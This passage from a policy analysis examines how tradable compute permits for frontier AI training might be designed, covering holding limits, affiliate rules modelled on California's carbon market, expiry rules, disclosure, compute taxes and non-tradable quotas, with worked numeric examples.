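These percentage limits would be much more restrictive in a small compute market. If the cap covered only the five frontier developers, a 25% limit would restrict OpenAI, which accounts for 28% of their combined use, and Google DeepMind, which accounts for 26%. If the cap covered all AI compute, a 25% limit would restrict no one, but a 3% limit would be too low to cover a full year's needs at any of the five.

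A limit on how many permits one firm can use may do more harm than the market power it prevents. In the worked example, the large firm's efficient share is two-thirds of the 90-permit cap. If it could never use more than 25% of the cap, it would get 22.5 permits. The small firms have a use for only 60, so 7.5 would go unused. The loss would be $2,053, compared with $864 from a dominant buyer with no free permits.

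### Which companies share a limit?

California makes affiliated companies share one holding limit, so that a company can't get round the limit by setting up subsidiaries. *Disclosure of corporate associations*, a guide to the state's rules, explains that two companies are associated if one holds more than 20% of a class of the other's shares. But they share a limit only if the association is direct, which broadly means majority ownership or control. A minority stake like Google's or Amazon's in Anthropic would not by itself make the two companies share a limit.

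Under California's new rules, two companies may also have to share a limit if one person knows both their permit holdings, or if the same commodity trading adviser works for both. Exemptions include some consultants who work only for companies that need permits. The California Air Resources Board estimated that the changes would force firms to release about 23 million permits. It gave them until the end of 2029 to divide up their limits, because a sudden sale might have disrupted the market.

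California also bans a company from holding permits on another's behalf. A similar ban on compute permits would stop a frontier developer from having a friendly start-up hold permits for it. It could also stop a cloud company from holding permits for its small customers, unless the cloud company were the one required to surrender them.

### A training run that needs 40% of the cap

Suppose a regulator caps frontier training at 100 permits, and one developer wants 40 of them for a run that would be worthless if it were any smaller. Other developers would pay $60 for each of those permits. With a 25% limit, the run can't go ahead. Whether the limit does good depends on why the developer wants the permits:

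| | Genuine need | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the run | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Extra profit from rivals' shortage | $0 | $1,200 |
| Most the developer would pay per permit | $100 | $70 |
| Effect of a 25% limit on total value | loses $1,600 | saves $800 |

In both cases the developer outbids its rivals, buys 40 permits and uses them all, so the trading records look the same. On these figures, the limit does more good than harm only if exclusion is more than twice as likely as genuine need.

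More frequent surrender would ease this dilemma. If the run takes a year and the developer surrenders permits every quarter, it needs only about ten at a time and stays well below a holding limit of 25. But if a purchase limit restricts it to 25% of each quarterly auction, it can buy only 25 permits there over the year and has to buy the other 15 in the resale market.

A regulator could also exempt permits from the holding limit if a developer had locked them into an account for a registered training run and could no longer sell them. California has a similar limited exemption for permits that companies set aside for surrender. Locking permits stops a firm from buying them to resell at a higher price, but it keeps them from rivals just as hoarding does. The regulator would need to take back permits from runs that never started, and developers would have to disclose their plans.

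Bossy and colleagues model a carbon auction that ties each producer's purchases to the most it could emit. For compute, the equivalent would be the number of permits a developer could use on the chips it owns or rents. A developer with enough machines for the large run could buy 40 permits, while one with few machines couldn't buy permits just to leave them unused. But the rule would let the developers with the most chips buy the most permits, and a newcomer would have to wait for its machines to arrive before buying any.

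None of these limits would work well for Plan A, because a company uses up its permit when it builds a chip. It could build most of the world's chips while holding very few unused permits, so the regulator would have to limit ownership of the chips.

### Expiry and use-it-or-lose-it rules

Expiry dates stop a firm from building up a stock of permits over several years, and the Korean and Chinese limits on saving permits are milder versions of this rule. But expiry can waste permits and weaken small sellers facing a large buyer.

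A use-it-or-lose-it rule goes further, because a firm that leaves a permit unused also loses its claim to future ones. The danger is that firms may use permits they don't need just to keep that claim. Airlines face such a rule with airport slots, which are rights to land or take off at a busy airport at a set time. In the EU, an airline normally has to use at least 80% of a series of slots to keep it for the next equivalent season. The EU had lowered this to 50% by the winter of 2021–22 because of the pandemic, but Lufthansa's chief executive still said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. The European Commission disputed that its rules forced airlines to fly empty planes.

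Computing is even easier to waste. Suppose a developer will receive a free permit worth $60 next year only if it uses this year's. The only work it has to run is worth $5 and costs $20 to run. It loses $15 on the work but gets the $60 permit, so it runs the machines. A start-up that would have paid $40 for this year's permit goes without.

The regulator could count a sale as use. The developer would then sell the permit for $40 and still receive the next one, and nobody would run pointless jobs. But a company that had given up AI could keep collecting free permits to sell. An auction avoids both problems because past use doesn't entitle anyone to future permits.

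### Disclosure, monitors and competition law

Disclosure makes it harder for a large firm to hide its stock of permits. The California Code of Regulations requires traders to tell the regulator the price of each transfer and, for trades on an exchange, which contract they used. Some transfers, such as those between affiliates, are exempt. In the third quarter of 2024, about 7.5 million permits changed hands without a price, compared with 85 million at a stated price. Companies must now submit documents with unpriced transfers so that officials can check whether the deals were genuine.

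After each auction, California publishes the price, the bidders' names and a summary of purchases that doesn't identify the buyers. Bidders are not allowed to reveal their bids or whether they plan to take part. An adviser to several bidders must declare, under penalty of perjury, that it isn't passing information between them. These rules make collusion harder but still let outsiders see how concentrated the purchases were.

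A market monitor can examine the confidential records for suspicious patterns. RGGI hires an outside firm, Potomac Economics, to monitor its auctions and resale market and publish regular reports. A monitor for compute permits would need data on chips and training plans as well as trades, because it can't interpret a firm's permit holdings without knowing how many permits the firm can use. Those data would be very valuable to competitors, and a leak could harm a developer more than the market power the monitor was meant to prevent.

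These protections also create work for small firms. In California, a bidder must apply at least 30 days before an auction. At least 12 days before, it must provide cash, a bond or a letter of credit covering the full value of its bids. It can bid only in multiples of 1,000 permits. A compute regulator could allow smaller bids and simpler applications from small laboratories, provided it checked that they weren't bidding for someone else.

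Competition law is most useful against agreements and takeovers. It forbids rival developers from agreeing to hold back permits or to share the cost of keeping out a newcomer. American merger law also covers purchases of assets, so the authorities could block a developer from buying a rival's whole stock of permits. But tacit collusion involves no agreement to prosecute, and American law generally allows a firm that gained its monopoly lawfully to charge a high price. Even a strong case could take years, which may be too late for an excluded developer.

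### Taxing compute instead

A tax on compute would remove the strategies that depend on the permit market, as von der Fehr argued about a tax on pollution. Montero concludes that a simple tax is better than free permits when firms have market power, because every firm still faces the same price. He adds that an auction with honest bidding would remove the tax's advantage.

In the worked example, a tax of $60 per unit would lead the large firm to use 60 units and the small firms to use 30 between them, which is the efficient result. But the regulator would have to know that $60 was the right figure. If new developers doubled the number of small firms, total use under the tax would rise to 120 units, a third more than intended. A permit market would hold the total at 90 and let the price rise to about $75.

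The tax might also have to be very high to make much difference. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres, meant to cut pollution, not to ration computing. For one megawatt of chips running all year, it would cost about $456,000, roughly 1% of the $42 million that a start-up would pay to rent those chips at $10 an hour each. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax would penalise data centres that use clean energy and would encourage companies to relocate.

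Small developers would pay the tax from their first unit unless the government exempted them. A rate that rises with use would protect them, though large developers might then have to give up more valuable work than small ones.

Evasion could be another weakness. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that Plan A's permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. This advantage is much smaller for FLOP permits, because a regulator has to count FLOP after the machines are running.

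### Quotas that nobody can trade

Non-tradable quotas keep a firm limit on computing but remove the market. The design mentioned earlier caps each company's research compute and places a rising tax on use below the cap. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof would add a limit on individual training runs. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage the added risk.

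felipecalerof prefers this to cap-and-trade partly because a FLOP at a frontier laboratory may be more dangerous than one at a start-up, whereas a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from. Christoph's risk multipliers are meant to deal with that difference, but they depend on accurate scores. A quota for each company also prevents any one of them from buying up the others' research capacity.

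Without trade, however, mistakes in the initial allocation cost more. In the earlier example where the number of small firms doubled, the large firm started with 15 permits too many, but it sold most of them and the loss was $25. If nobody could trade, the loss would have been $225.

Company caps also fix the industry total only if the number of companies stays the same. A developer could split itself into two companies to get two caps, as felipecalerof notes, so the regulator would again need rules on affiliates. Because the caps mainly restrict the leaders, they could help other developers catch up. That would improve competition, but it might also increase the number of companies with dangerous models.

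The AI Futures Project expects companies to look for ways round the minimum shares of computing it proposes for outside customers and safety work. For example, a developer could sell computing to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The group would ban companies from buying data generated by outside AI systems and from training on their customers' data. It would also start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once auditors were confident the rule worked.

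Even under a ban on trade, a developer could get the use of a rival's quota by buying the whole company or paying it to carry out the work. The regulator would have to decide whether a merged company kept both quotas. If it did, a large developer could still remove a competitor by buying it, and might have to take on its staff and machines just to get the quota.
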